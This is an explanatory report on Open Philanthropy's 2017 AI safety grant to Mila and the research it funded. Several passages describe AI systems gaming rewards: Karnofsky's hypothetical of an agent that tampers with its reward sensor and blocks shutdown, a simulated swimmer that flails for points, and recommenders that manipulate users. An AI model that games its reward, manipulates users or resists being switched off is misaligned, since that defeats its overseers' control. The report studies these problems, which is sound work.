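# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Mila and Yoshua Bengio's turn to AI risk

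## Who were the funder, the institute and Yoshua Bengio in 2017?

In July 2017 the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), now called Mila. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led it, had helped invent the methods behind modern AI. Six years later he became one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction.

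### Bengio and Mila

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, where he has worked for more than three decades. His field is deep learning, which builds AI from neural networks. These are programs with many layers of simple connected units, and they learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. According to a 2023 profile in Time, Bengio showed in 2003 that a neural network could learn the patterns of human language by learning to predict the next word. ChatGPT works on the same principle. In 2014 he and Ian Goodfellow found a way to train two networks against each other, one producing content and the other judging it. After Open Philanthropy made its grant, he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

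Hinton and LeCun had by then taken posts at Google and Facebook. Bengio stayed at his university and told Time that he was "really an academic at heart". This was useful to a funder because a professor who stays at a university keeps training students.

In 2017, Mila was a research group at the Université de Montréal, led by Bengio and six other professors. Five more researchers were associate members, including Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup of McGill University, who received a third of the grant. In its public account of the grant, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), Open Philanthropy ranked the group among "the very top deep learning labs in academia". Its technical advisors had told it that many of the most talented people in machine learning (the wider field that includes deep learning) spent time in Bengio's lab before moving to other universities or to industry.

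### What "AI safety" meant

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Much of it starts from the observation that a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still not do what they wanted. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, gave an example for lay readers in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to maximise a number, its reward. The AI company DeepMind had built one that played many Atari video games very well, using the game score as its reward. A far more capable system of this type, working in the real world, could find that the surest way to maximise its reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it, so that the sensor always shows the highest possible value, and then to keep anyone from switching the system off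 or repairing the sensor. This would formally be a correct solution to the problem the designers set, but it would be useless to them and possibly dangerous.

The last step in the example is loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Loss of control is one source of catastrophic risk, which here means the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, up to human extinction. Another is misuse, where the system works as intended but the people in charge of it use it to do harm. Karnofsky worried about both because the potential harm was so large. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, given that people would take measures against it, and he did not think these risks applied to the AI systems of 2016 at all.

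How urgent all this looks depends a lot on a person's timeline, their estimate of how long it will take AI to reach human-level ability. The best evidence of what machine learning researchers believed around the time of the grant is a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at the field's two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. On aggregate, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine.

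These estimates varied with the wording of the question and the background of the respondent. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents a closely related question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% point moved out to 122 years. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A timeline stated in this period, including Bengio's, is probably best read as a loose impression and not as a calculation.

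### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), one month before the Montreal grant. Tuna and Moskovitz have provided most of the money it directs, more than $4 billion by late 2025. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

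Open Philanthropy chooses causes by asking how important a problem is, how neglected it is by other funders, and how much money could help. It added risks from AI to its priorities in March 2015 and took its first sizeable step that summer through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The nonprofit had held a conference for AI researchers in Puerto Rico that January, after which Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 applicants competed for the first round of grants. Open Philanthropy helped review the proposals, concluded that Musk's money would not cover all the good ones, and added $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute announced about $7 million in awards to 37 teams in *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

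Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first set of grants explicitly aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Deep learning, by then the most active part of AI, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners, and Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets had put off some strong applicants from leading institutions. Many of the projects ran on about $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. The Montreal grant, by contrast, gave $600,000 a year to a deep learning lab.

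In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI risk would become a major priority and get more senior staff time than any other cause. He put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10% or more within 20 years. This was hardly a fringe view, since the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed that spring gave similar odds to an arguably more demanding milestone within 10 years. The funder differed from the typical machine learning professor in what it thought people should do about the prospect.

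Coefficient Giving now says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) was more modest about the first grant. It said that the programme had probably made safety research look more legitimate and drawn in researchers from neighbouring fields, but that it would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, whose money therefore probably added little to those benefits. The larger claim is stronger if it includes the bigger, later grants. For 2017 alone, *Timeline of AI safety* lists $30 million to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

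### A small field at the edge of machine learning

As late as 2014, that California institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did almost all the work called AI safety. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the two spent $1.75 million that year. Spending across the field rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These figures cover only groups that set out to reduce the danger from AI more intelligent than people, and leave out mainstream computer science that might turn out to be relevant. One year of the Montreal grant equalled about 9% of the field's 2016 total.

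The field also had few researchers. At the end of 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) estimated that about 1% of researchers were working on making AI safe. The estimate is rough, but nothing in the AI Impacts numbers indicates that it was far too low.

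Besides being small, the field of AI safety had developed outside university computer science departments, among philosophers and writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its early years it had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Many of its organisations also had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda included little on deep learning, and Karnofsky observed that few people at the safety organisations had substantial experience of mainstream machine learning research.

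The gap had begun to close by the time of the grant. In 2016 researchers, several of them at Google, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the philosophers' worries into five problems that a machine learning student could work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that paper as the point where the concerns became a technical agenda. The five problems included reward hacking, the type of failure in Karnofsky's example, and how to supervise a system when people cannot check everything it does.

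Publication counts show a similar pattern. For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched three databases of scholarly work from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked rise in research from 2015. But they defined the field broadly, and the biggest source of growth was work on making AI decisions understandable to people, much of it useful for ordinary products. The topics closest to loss of control, reward hacking and "interruptibility" (whether people can safely stop a system), drew much less attention. They also noted that many interesting ideas never reached peer-reviewed journals and appeared on blogs or in the comments beneath them, so an academic who followed only the usual conferences could have missed most of them.

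Many machine learning researchers supported research on AI risk. In the 2016 survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as human extinction. Only about a fifth of those invited answered, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so, although Grace and colleagues found only small differences in seniority, citations and country between those who replied and those who did not. But Karnofsky thought the field's culture and institutions gave researchers little incentive to work on the subject.

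### Why fund a famous professor?

Open Philanthropy wanted to build the field of AI safety by paying for the people and meetings that a research community needs before it can sustain itself. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, explained the reasoning in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). A new field needs professors who can host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can all meet, and each of these is hard to get without the others. Machine learning departments already had people with the right skills, so funding could help directly by giving some of them a reason to turn to safety early in their careers. Dewey said the grant to Bengio and his colleagues was one of the two largest that Open Philanthropy had made to senior academics, along with one to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

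Besides lab space, Bengio offered influence over students and other professors, who pay attention to what a scientist of his standing takes seriously. If one of the founders of deep learning worked on AI safety, colleagues would find it harder to dismiss the subject as science fiction. Karnofsky had said in 2016 that he would like to see leading AI researchers take leading roles in thinking about the risks.

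After watching the Future of Life Institute's projects for a year and a half, Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that researchers would mention safety in their proposals but continue work they would have done anyway. The same could presumably happen at a well-funded lab with a full research programme of its own.

Open Philanthropy could accept such a risk because it practises what it calls hits-based giving, which means accepting that many grants will fail in the expectation that a few enormous successes will make up for them. In April 2016 it wrote that it would even support work more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. By that standard, the Montreal grant could have been one of the organisation's best if it helped turn Bengio into a public advocate for AI safety, even if it produced very little useful research. The organisation has not advertised it as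 such. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* cites another 2017 grant, to the protein designer David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but does not include Bengio among its examples, though a short list of examples is weak evidence of how the organisation views the Montreal grant.

Bengio did become that advocate in the winter and spring after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than five years after the award. Did the grant help cause the change?

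## What did the grant pay for, and what did the funder expect?

Open Philanthropy settled the size of the 2017 grant by asking the professors how much they could use. Bengio said his group could productively spend another $400,000 a year on AI safety research. Open Philanthropy gave him and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal $1.6 million, the full amount for four years. Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, who wanted to work on the same agenda at McGill University, estimated that they could use $200,000 a year between them and received $800,000.

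Open Philanthropy published no staffing plan, so it is unclear how many people this paid for. A similar grant to the machine learning professor Percy Liang gives a rough idea. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University*, about $334,000 a year was to support three graduate students and work that would take up a fifth of Liang's research time. At that rate, Bengio's $400,000 would have covered three or four students. In late 2016 he was supervising 25 students and five postdoctoral researchers, according to VentureBeat. The grant could have paid for perhaps an eighth of his group, or somewhat more if students cost less in Montreal.

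### Mila's other money

Open Philanthropy's impression was that Mila was "already fairly well-funded" and had only limited use for more money, which if anything understated Mila's funding. In November 2016, Google announced US$3.375 million (C$4.5 million) over three years for Bengio and seven colleagues, including Pineau and Precup (Google, 2016). Bengio told VentureBeat that this was more than any private company had given them before, though IBM, Samsung and Intel had also backed him. Two months later, Microsoft promised $7 million over five years, with $6 million for the Université de Montréal and $1 million for McGill, according to Mila (2017). Mila's announcement does not specify Canadian or US dollars, but in either currency, Google and Microsoft together were giving the Montreal researchers roughly four times as much each year as Open Philanthropy would.

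Governments promised far more money. In September 2016 the Canadian government awarded C$93.6 million to IVADO, a data science alliance of the Université de Montréal and two affiliated schools. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Bibeau announces $213,187,000 to transform research at Université de Montréal* (2016) described the plan as "research to provide computers with quasi-human-level performance". The March 2017 federal budget proposed C$125 million for a national AI strategy, according to the Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). On May 15 the premier of Quebec announced another C$100 million over five years for an AI cluster, according to HEC Montréal's *Quebec Investing to Stimulate Research and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

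Mila's share of this was large. *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020), a critical study of how few people controlled the province's AI spending, counted C$144 million in public money announced for Mila from summer 2017 onwards, most of it over five years. That may be a little high, because it includes all of Quebec's C$100 million, although the province's advisory committee recommended C$80 million for Mila. The 2017 grant was worth about C$800,000 a year at the exchange rate Google used. On either figure, that was about 3% of what governments were promising Mila each year.

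A grant of this size could hardly increase the total amount of research at Mila. Bengio himself had named the $400,000 ceiling, so lack of money was probably not what kept his group from doing more safety research. But of the larger funders, Google wanted progress on systems that understand and generate natural language, among other things, and the governments wanted companies and jobs. The 2017 grant was specifically for safety, so it could change what a few students worked on. Whether it did depends on what they would have worked on otherwise.

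The other funding also makes it unlikely that Bengio adopted his later views because of the grant. He had chosen to stay independent of Google while accepting its support, and he had little reason to take on a much smaller funder's opinions for $400,000 a year.

The McGill professors soon had competing commitments. Both received federally funded research chairs in 2018 or 2019. Colleret and Gingras list Pineau's industrial affiliation at the time as Facebook and Precup's as Google DeepMind. Both could still do safety research at McGill, but their industry jobs presumably left them less time for it.

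### What Open Philanthropy wanted

In its technical work on AI risk in 2017, Open Philanthropy mainly wanted more high-quality research on AI safety and more people who knew both machine learning and the potential risks well. A grant could serve these aims directly by paying for such work, and indirectly by attracting talented students, giving machine learning researchers good examples of safety work that drew on their skills, and providing leadership for the wider field.

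Open Philanthropy had nearly the same goals for its other academic grants that year, including those to Liang and to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who studied how robots misbehave when their designers specify the wrong objective. The Montreal grant stood out for the number of strong researchers who passed through Bengio's lab. Open Philanthropy thought that few potential grantees were better placed to build a "talent pipeline" for AI safety, since students who took up the subject in Montreal might continue with it in their next jobs. The calibre of the students also made Open Philanthropy more confident that the research would be good.

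Dewey said in his 2017 talk that more students would arrive at Mila that autumn and that he hoped to involve them. He thought it made sense to train PhD students even if human-level AI was less than 20 years away, because they could start working on the problems right away. Until then, Open Philanthropy had supported students mainly through their professors, but it was planning a fellowship that would pay them directly.

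Open Philanthropy also thought Bengio himself would probably be a valuable member of the AI safety research community and would encourage his lab to take part, for instance by sending people to workshops.

The grant was a modest part of the funder's budget. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the year's spending on AI risk at about $40 million, of which the Montreal grant would be 6%. He named three grants for technical safety research, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley lab and Liang, but not Montreal's, although it was larger than Liang's. He gave no reason, and there may not have been one. Still, Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have regarded Bengio as its most important grantee at the time.

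### The research plan and the advisers' doubts

Bengio presented several possible research directions and initial ideas for pursuing them. Open Philanthropy did not publish the list, so it is hard to compare the plan with the results. He was also free to spend the money on whichever AI safety projects later seemed most promising. Open Philanthropy particularly wanted his students to explore their own ideas and discuss them with its technical advisers and other grantees. It allowed this flexibility because it thought the field was too new for anyone to know which approaches would work.

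Some of those advisers had reservations about Bengio's proposal and gave what Open Philanthropy called "significant feedback". They thought parts of the agenda were quite likely to be valuable and were less sure about other parts. Open Philanthropy did not name the advisers or describe their objections. A year earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had named four of the funder's technical advisers when it announced its own grant (MIRI 2016): Christopher Olah of Google Brain, Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. All four had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some of them may well have read Bengio's plan, but this is a guess.

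Dewey's talk gives a better idea of what the funder would have counted as promising. He named two priorities, reward learning and reliability. In reward learning, an AI system works out what people want by interacting with them, instead of pursuing a goal that is easy to measure, and acts cautiously while it is unsure. Reliability is a concern because developers can train a system in only a small fraction of the situations it will later meet, and they need to know that it will not behave very differently in the rest.

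Open Philanthropy was not especially worried about the reservations, which seems reasonable given how it treated other grantees. It also had disagreements with Liang, and could easily imagine coming round to his view. In October 2017 it renewed its support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the institute's research. But a positive review by an outstanding machine learning researcher had persuaded it that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable.

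However, Open Philanthropy appears to have vetted the Montreal grant less thoroughly than the Stanford one. Liang received $25,000 in March 2017 to spend time on his application. He described the problems he would study, and two advisers reviewed the description and recommended the grant. For Bengio, Open Philanthropy mentions conversations with him and several of his students, and high praise from its advisers for his abilities, reputation and goals. It may have done more than it published. Mila's staff also read the account before publication, so Open Philanthropy probably expressed its doubts politely.

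### Was Bengio's own opinion a target?

Open Philanthropy planned to keep talking with Bengio and his team until they reached "a greater degree of mutual understanding" about his research agenda, meaning which problems were worth working on and why. It never listed changing his mind about AI risk among its goals. Such discussions can persuade either side. In the discussions with Liang, Dewey changed his mind about a line of research he had at first doubted.

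By its own account, Open Philanthropy had found "significant overlap between [Bengio's] perspective on AI safety and ours" before it made the grant, and Bengio was excited to join in its work. This makes it harder to credit the grant with his later warnings. If a funder picks scientists who already share its concerns, its grantees will still worry more about AI than their colleagues do years later, even if the money did not change a single mind.

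But "overlap" is vague. In 2017 a researcher could agree that reward hacking was a real problem worth studying and still believe that human-level AI was many decades off. Open Philanthropy did not say whether it and Bengio agreed about timelines or the chance of catastrophe, the beliefs that matter most for the 2023 shift.

The grant could still have influenced Bengio's views, even though this was not a stated goal. Dewey described the organisation's approach to academics as personal and "hands-on". He thought its interests were somewhat unusual and hard to communicate, so it needed to spend real time with professors and students. If this contact influenced Bengio, that was a by-product of a grant meant to produce research and researchers.

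### Follow-up and renewal

Open Philanthropy planned to spend several days in Montreal in the first few months of the grant, meeting Bengio's co-investigators and discussing the project. It expected to talk to Bengio about his projects and results six months after the start and once a year after that, and to publish notes if a conversation warranted them. That meant three or four scheduled conversations over the life of the grant. Liang could expect one about every six months, with informal discussions roughly monthly in between. The Montreal schedule was quite loose for a grant that depended on a closer understanding with Bengio, though nothing prevented the two sides from talking more often.

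Bengio was free to choose his projects, and Open Philanthropy would decide in 2020 whether to renew its support. It would probably renew if its technical advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well, and if it and Bengio had reached a better shared understanding of how his research would be valuable. It would probably refuse if he was spending half or more of the money on directions it did not find particularly promising. This was stricter than its standard for the first grant, which it would have considered worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed, including the parts it doubted.

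Several of these expectations are specific enough to check against what happened:

- The professors would produce technical research on AI safety, with more than half of Bengio's money going to directions that Open Philanthropy thought promising.
- Students at Mila, including some of those who arrived in autumn 2017, would take up the subject, and some would carry it into later jobs.
- Bengio would become an active member of the AI safety community, and people from his lab would come to its workshops.
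- Bengio and Open Philanthropy would agree more closely about his research agenda by 2020.
- If the research and the discussions went well, Open Philanthropy would renew the grant.

The first is the easiest to test, because researchers usually name their funders in their papers. The second is much harder to test, because a student who went from Mila into safety research might have done so without the grant, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many such students would count as success.

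Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists the award under May 2017, while Open Philanthropy dates it to July. Open Philanthropy probably decided on the Montreal grant in the spring and completed the paperwork in the summer. Karnofsky noted at the start of that year that months often passed between deciding to recommend a grant and announcing it, and Liang's grant, which both organisations date to May, did not begin until July.

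Open Philanthropy wrote that the Montreal grant would conclude in 2020, but four years from July 2017 would run to the middle of 2021, as Liang's grant did. It may have been thinking of four yearly payments, the last in 2020, or it may have made a mistake. A search for the research that the grant supported should therefore cover at least 2017 to 2021, and somewhat later for papers that were slow to appear.

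## What research came out of the money?

In at least three papers from 2017 and 2018, McGill researchers thanked Open Philanthropy for its support. Precup co-wrote all three, and Pineau co-wrote two. Only one is mainly about safety, and Bengio didn't co-write any of them.

### What acknowledgements can show

The main public evidence of what a research grant paid for is the funding acknowledgement, a note in a paper that names its funders. Universities do not normally publish which grant paid which student, so there is little other evidence.

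Acknowledgements undercount what a grant supported. Students may not know which of their supervisor's grants pays them, or forget to mention it. Many AI conferences review papers anonymously, so researchers take the acknowledgements out before they submit and don't always put them back.

A paper from Pineau's group on the dangers of chatbots shows the problem. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, a definition they took from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They warned about badly specified objectives and called for research on how people could interrupt a chatbot that misbehaves. In one experiment they hid ten made-up secrets among 10,000 exchanges from a technical support forum and trained a simple chatbot on the result. When given the first half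 of a secret, the chatbot supplied the second half almost every time, unless the secret consisted of words common in the other exchanges.

The paper came out in November 2017, four months after the award, and is the sort of work the 2017 grant could have paid for. It has no acknowledgements, though somebody must have paid for it, so the lack of any mention of Open Philanthropy is not evidence either way. One possible funder is Canada's science research council, NSERC, which had awarded Pineau C$120,000 in June 2017 for research on chatbots that learn by trial and error. According to NSERC's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Systems* (2017), the money was to last until the 2020–21 financial year, almost the same period as the Montreal grant.

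Acknowledgements can also overstate a funder's role. A lab with several grants often pools them, and its members then thank every funder on every paper. Even a precise acknowledgement only shows where the money came from, and the researchers might have done the same work with other funding.

### Safe Option-Critic

The clearest case is *Safe Option-Critic* (2018), from Precup's group. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup proposed a way to make a reinforcement learning system avoid situations where its rewards are hard to predict. They thanked Open Philanthropy "for funding this work" and a national computing service for the use of its machines, and named no other funder.

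Their method builds on how such a system learns. The system, or agent, keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward it can expect from now on. It counts later rewards for a little less than immediate ones, multiplying by a discount factor γ (here 0.99) for each step of delay. After every step the agent compares its old estimate with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γQ(next) − Q(now)

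Here r is the reward the agent has just received. Suppose the agent estimated that its earlier position was worth 40 points, received nothing on this step, and is now in a position worth 45. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 45 − 40 = 4.55. Because the error is positive, the agent raises its estimate for the earlier position.

The "options" in the title are skills that last for many steps. For example, going to the market is an option made up of muscle movements, which are the basic actions. Each option has a set of situations in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions, and a rule for when to stop. In 2017, Precup and two colleagues had published option-critic, a method that lets an agent learn useful options itself instead of relying on a programmer to supply them.

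Jain and colleagues added a measure they called controllability:

C = −E[δ²]

E stands for the average over the actions the agent might take. Once the agent has learned well, its errors average out to zero, so the average squared error is their variance. A situation with unpredictable results has a large variance and so a very negative C. The agent maximises Q + ψC instead of Q alone. The number ψ sets the size of the penalty for unpredictability, and at ψ = 0 the method is the same as ordinary option-critic.

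The first test was a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways, with a goal worth 50 points. Ordinary squares gave no reward, and slippery ones gave a random reward drawn evenly from between −15 and 15. That reward averages 0, so an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid slippery squares. But the variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, which here is 30² / 12 = 75. If ψ were 0.1, the penalty for a slippery square would be 7.5 points.

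That is enough to change the agent's route. For an agent ten steps from the goal, the 50 points are worth about 45.2 after discounting, or about 43.0 if it takes a detour of five more steps. An ordinary agent therefore takes the shorter route over the slippery floor, while the penalised agent values that route at only 37.7 and goes around. This example simplifies the method a little, since Jain and colleagues applied the penalty only to the square and option with which each attempt began. But the starting squares were random, so over many attempts the penalty could still affect behaviour across the grid.

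They trained agents with four options for 600 attempts each and repeated the process 200 times. Agents trained with the best value of ψ, 0.05, visited the slippery squares less often, and their total rewards varied less between attempts. Ordinary agents used the two doorways about equally, while the penalised ones favoured the route without the slippery floor. In a second test, balancing a pole on a moving cart, a moderate penalty also made learning faster and more consistent.

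The hardest test used three Atari games. The scores below are averages over 100 games played after training, with the standard deviation in brackets where it matters most.

| Weight on predictability (ψ) | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary options) | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
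| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

With the best setting for each game, the penalty raised the score by 19% in Ms. Pac-Man, 22% in Amidar and 5% in Q\*bert. Scores varied enough between games that the Q\*bert gain could be luck, though the scores there became much steadier. An older method without options still scored higher at Q\*bert, with 21,308.

The results also depend heavily on the value of ψ. Setting it to 0.05 helped in two games and hurt in Amidar, and at 0.25 the Q\*bert agent practically stopped scoring. Jain and colleagues attribute this to extreme risk aversion: an agent that avoids everything uncertain doesn't explore enough to learn the game. Anyone using the method would have to find the right value by trial and error, which is a problem in settings where errors are dangerous.

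### Does avoiding variable rewards help people stay in control?

Such a penalty could prevent some serious accidents. For example, an action might earn 1 point 999 times out of 1,000 and lose 1,000 points the other time. The average is almost zero, so an ordinary agent has little reason to take or avoid it. But the variance is about 1,000, so with ψ at 0.1 the penalty would be about 100 points, and an agent that had learned this would avoid the action.

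But with this method, it can learn this only by first suffering the loss. That is acceptable in a video game, but it doesn't help prevent a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

The penalty also has a deeper mismatch with loss of control, because "controllability" here refers to how well the agent can predict its own results, not whether people can control the agent. In Karnofsky's example, a system that has tampered with its reward sensor always receives the maximum, so its reward is perfectly predictable. The temporal-difference error falls to zero, and controllability reaches its highest value. The penalty would not discourage the tampering, and would favor it over honest work with variable results. It might also give the agent a reason to avoid people who could switch it off, because interruptions make rewards harder to predict.

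Jain and colleagues did not claim to have solved any of this. They defined safety as preventing undesirable behaviour, in particular by reducing visits to undesirable states during learning. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and recent work on misspecified and corrupted rewards, so they knew the literature that Open Philanthropy cared about. Their method seems strongest as a contribution to reliability, one of Dewey's two priorities. However, they tested their agents only in the environments where they had trained them, and Dewey's main worry was how agents would behave in new ones.

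It is also hard to know whether the grant led Precup to the subject. She had co-written a paper on exploration that takes risk into account in 2005, and she and Clement Gehring had introduced this notion of controllability in 2013. The 2018 paper extended it to options, another of her long-standing interests. Open Philanthropy's money may have let two younger researchers spend time on the problem, but the research direction predated the grant. Open Philanthropy had worried about something similar after its first grants to academics.

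### Two papers from September 2017

The other two papers appeared only two months after the award. In both, the researchers thanked Open Philanthropy alongside NSERC, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and an Amazon programme that provides computing time. These lists don't show what each funder paid for.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), which Pineau and Precup wrote with Peter Henderson and three others, is about whether published results in reinforcement learning can be trusted. In one experiment, they trained the same algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged animal run, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the averages. The difference was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), as if the groups had come from different algorithms.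 Researchers at the time often reported averages of fewer than five runs, or only their best runs, so some of the progress they announced may have been luck.

This is also a reason for caution about the Atari scores from *Safe Option-Critic*. The spread in those scores comes from playing 100 games after training, so it doesn't show how much retraining the agents with a different seed would change the results.

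Henderson and his co-authors also found that a good score can hide bad behaviour. In a simulated swimming task, an agent could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing instead of swimming properly. From the scores alone, it would appear to be learning. They recommended that researchers show how their agents behave as well as how they score. The flailing is a mild version of reward hacking, though they presented it as a measurement problem and mentioned safe reinforcement learning only briefly.

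*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) and the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both still cite the paper. Better experimental standards help safety researchers, since a safety method that only works with a lucky seed is worthless. But they help people who are making AI more capable just as much, so very little of the paper's value is specific to the purpose of the grant.

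*OptionGAN* (2017) is closer to that purpose. Henderson, Pineau, Precup and their colleagues worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent watches an expert and tries to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. Their method divides the task among several options and learns a separate reward for each, instead of fitting a single reward to everything the expert does.

The division helped most when the expert and the learner faced different conditions. In one test, the experts had learned to move simulated bodies under gravity ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times Earth's. The learner saw 40 of their demonstrations and then had to move under normal gravity. On the running task, a version with a single reward scored 1,296 and one with four options scored 2,219, compared with an expert benchmark of 4,157. On simpler tasks without a change of gravity, the advantage was smaller or absent.

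*OptionGAN* was about reward learning, Dewey's other priority, but its experts were other computer programs whose rewards the researchers already knew. The learner was not designed to act cautiously where it had learned poorly. The technique could be part of the research Dewey had in mind, but it did not address how to learn rewards from people.

The grant probably did not prompt either paper. Henderson, Precup and two colleagues had already presented a workshop paper on reproducing reinforcement learning results that year, and experiments on this scale take months. The money most likely arrived while the work was under way and helped pay the people doing it.

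### Safety-related work with other funders, or none

Some Mila research looks at least as relevant as these papers but does not name Open Philanthropy. One example is *BabyAI* (2018), by Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, with Bengio as senior author. They built 19 increasingly difficult tasks in which an agent follows written instructions such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". They wanted people eventually to be able to teach such agents directly, but used a program in place of a human teacher. Even learning to go to a red ball in a single room with a 99% success rate took roughly 50,000 to 62,000 demonstrations, far more than any person would give. They estimated that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before human teaching was practical.

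Teaching an agent through interaction fits Dewey's interest in reward learning fairly well, though Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues presented it as a way to make AI assistants more useful and to study language learning. They thanked NSERC, the Canada Research Chairs programme, the national computing service and Nvidia. Bengio had plenty of other funding for this kind of research.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), the paper most directly concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, lists no funder. It studies systems that improve their scores by changing the people they serve. For example, a news recommender can get better at predicting clicks by learning what its users like, or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Most designers would consider the second method cheating, but a score based on clicks does not distinguish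 between the two.

To test when this happens, Krueger and colleagues made an agent play a simple game against its own past choices. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately but gained it a full point on the next turn. They designed the agent to maximize only its points on the current turn, so it should never have cooperated. With ordinary training, it almost never did. But when they added an outer layer of training that repeatedly copied the best-performing agents and discarded the worst, agents often learned to cooperate, influencing their own future even though the designers' stated goal had not changed. Moving the agents between copies of the game largely fixed the problem in this game but did not work well in a simulated news service.

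This is much closer to loss of control than anything in the three papers that credit Open Philanthropy. David Krueger and colleagues connected it to the fear that advanced AI systems will develop incentives to influence the world. Krueger and Tegan Maharaj were both at Mila, so the grant could have supported them. But the project also had important support outside Montreal. Krueger had begun the work with Jan Leike while at DeepMind, and he and his colleagues thanked the safety teams at DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their comments.

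### How does the output compare with the aim?

Open Philanthropy gave the money for "technical research on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". By that standard, the research that can be traced to the grant is modest. *Safe Option-Critic* is a safety paper, but about a fairly ordinary type of risk. *OptionGAN* contributes to a technique that safety researchers might use, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* improved standards across the field. None of the three addresses catastrophic risk directly.

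The papers that can be traced to the grant are probably a small fraction of those it supported. At the rate Open Philanthropy paid for students at Stanford, $600,000 a year would have covered five or six students. If each wrote one paper a year, the grant would have supported more than 20 papers over four years. The three known papers all date from the first half of the grant and come from McGill, which received a third of the money. Far less evidence links specific papers to the $1.6 million that went to Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal. Their papers may just be harder to trace, because Bengio's group was large and had many funders. But without that evidence, there is no way to check whether he spent more than half of his share on directions that Open Philanthropy found promising, as it had hoped he would.

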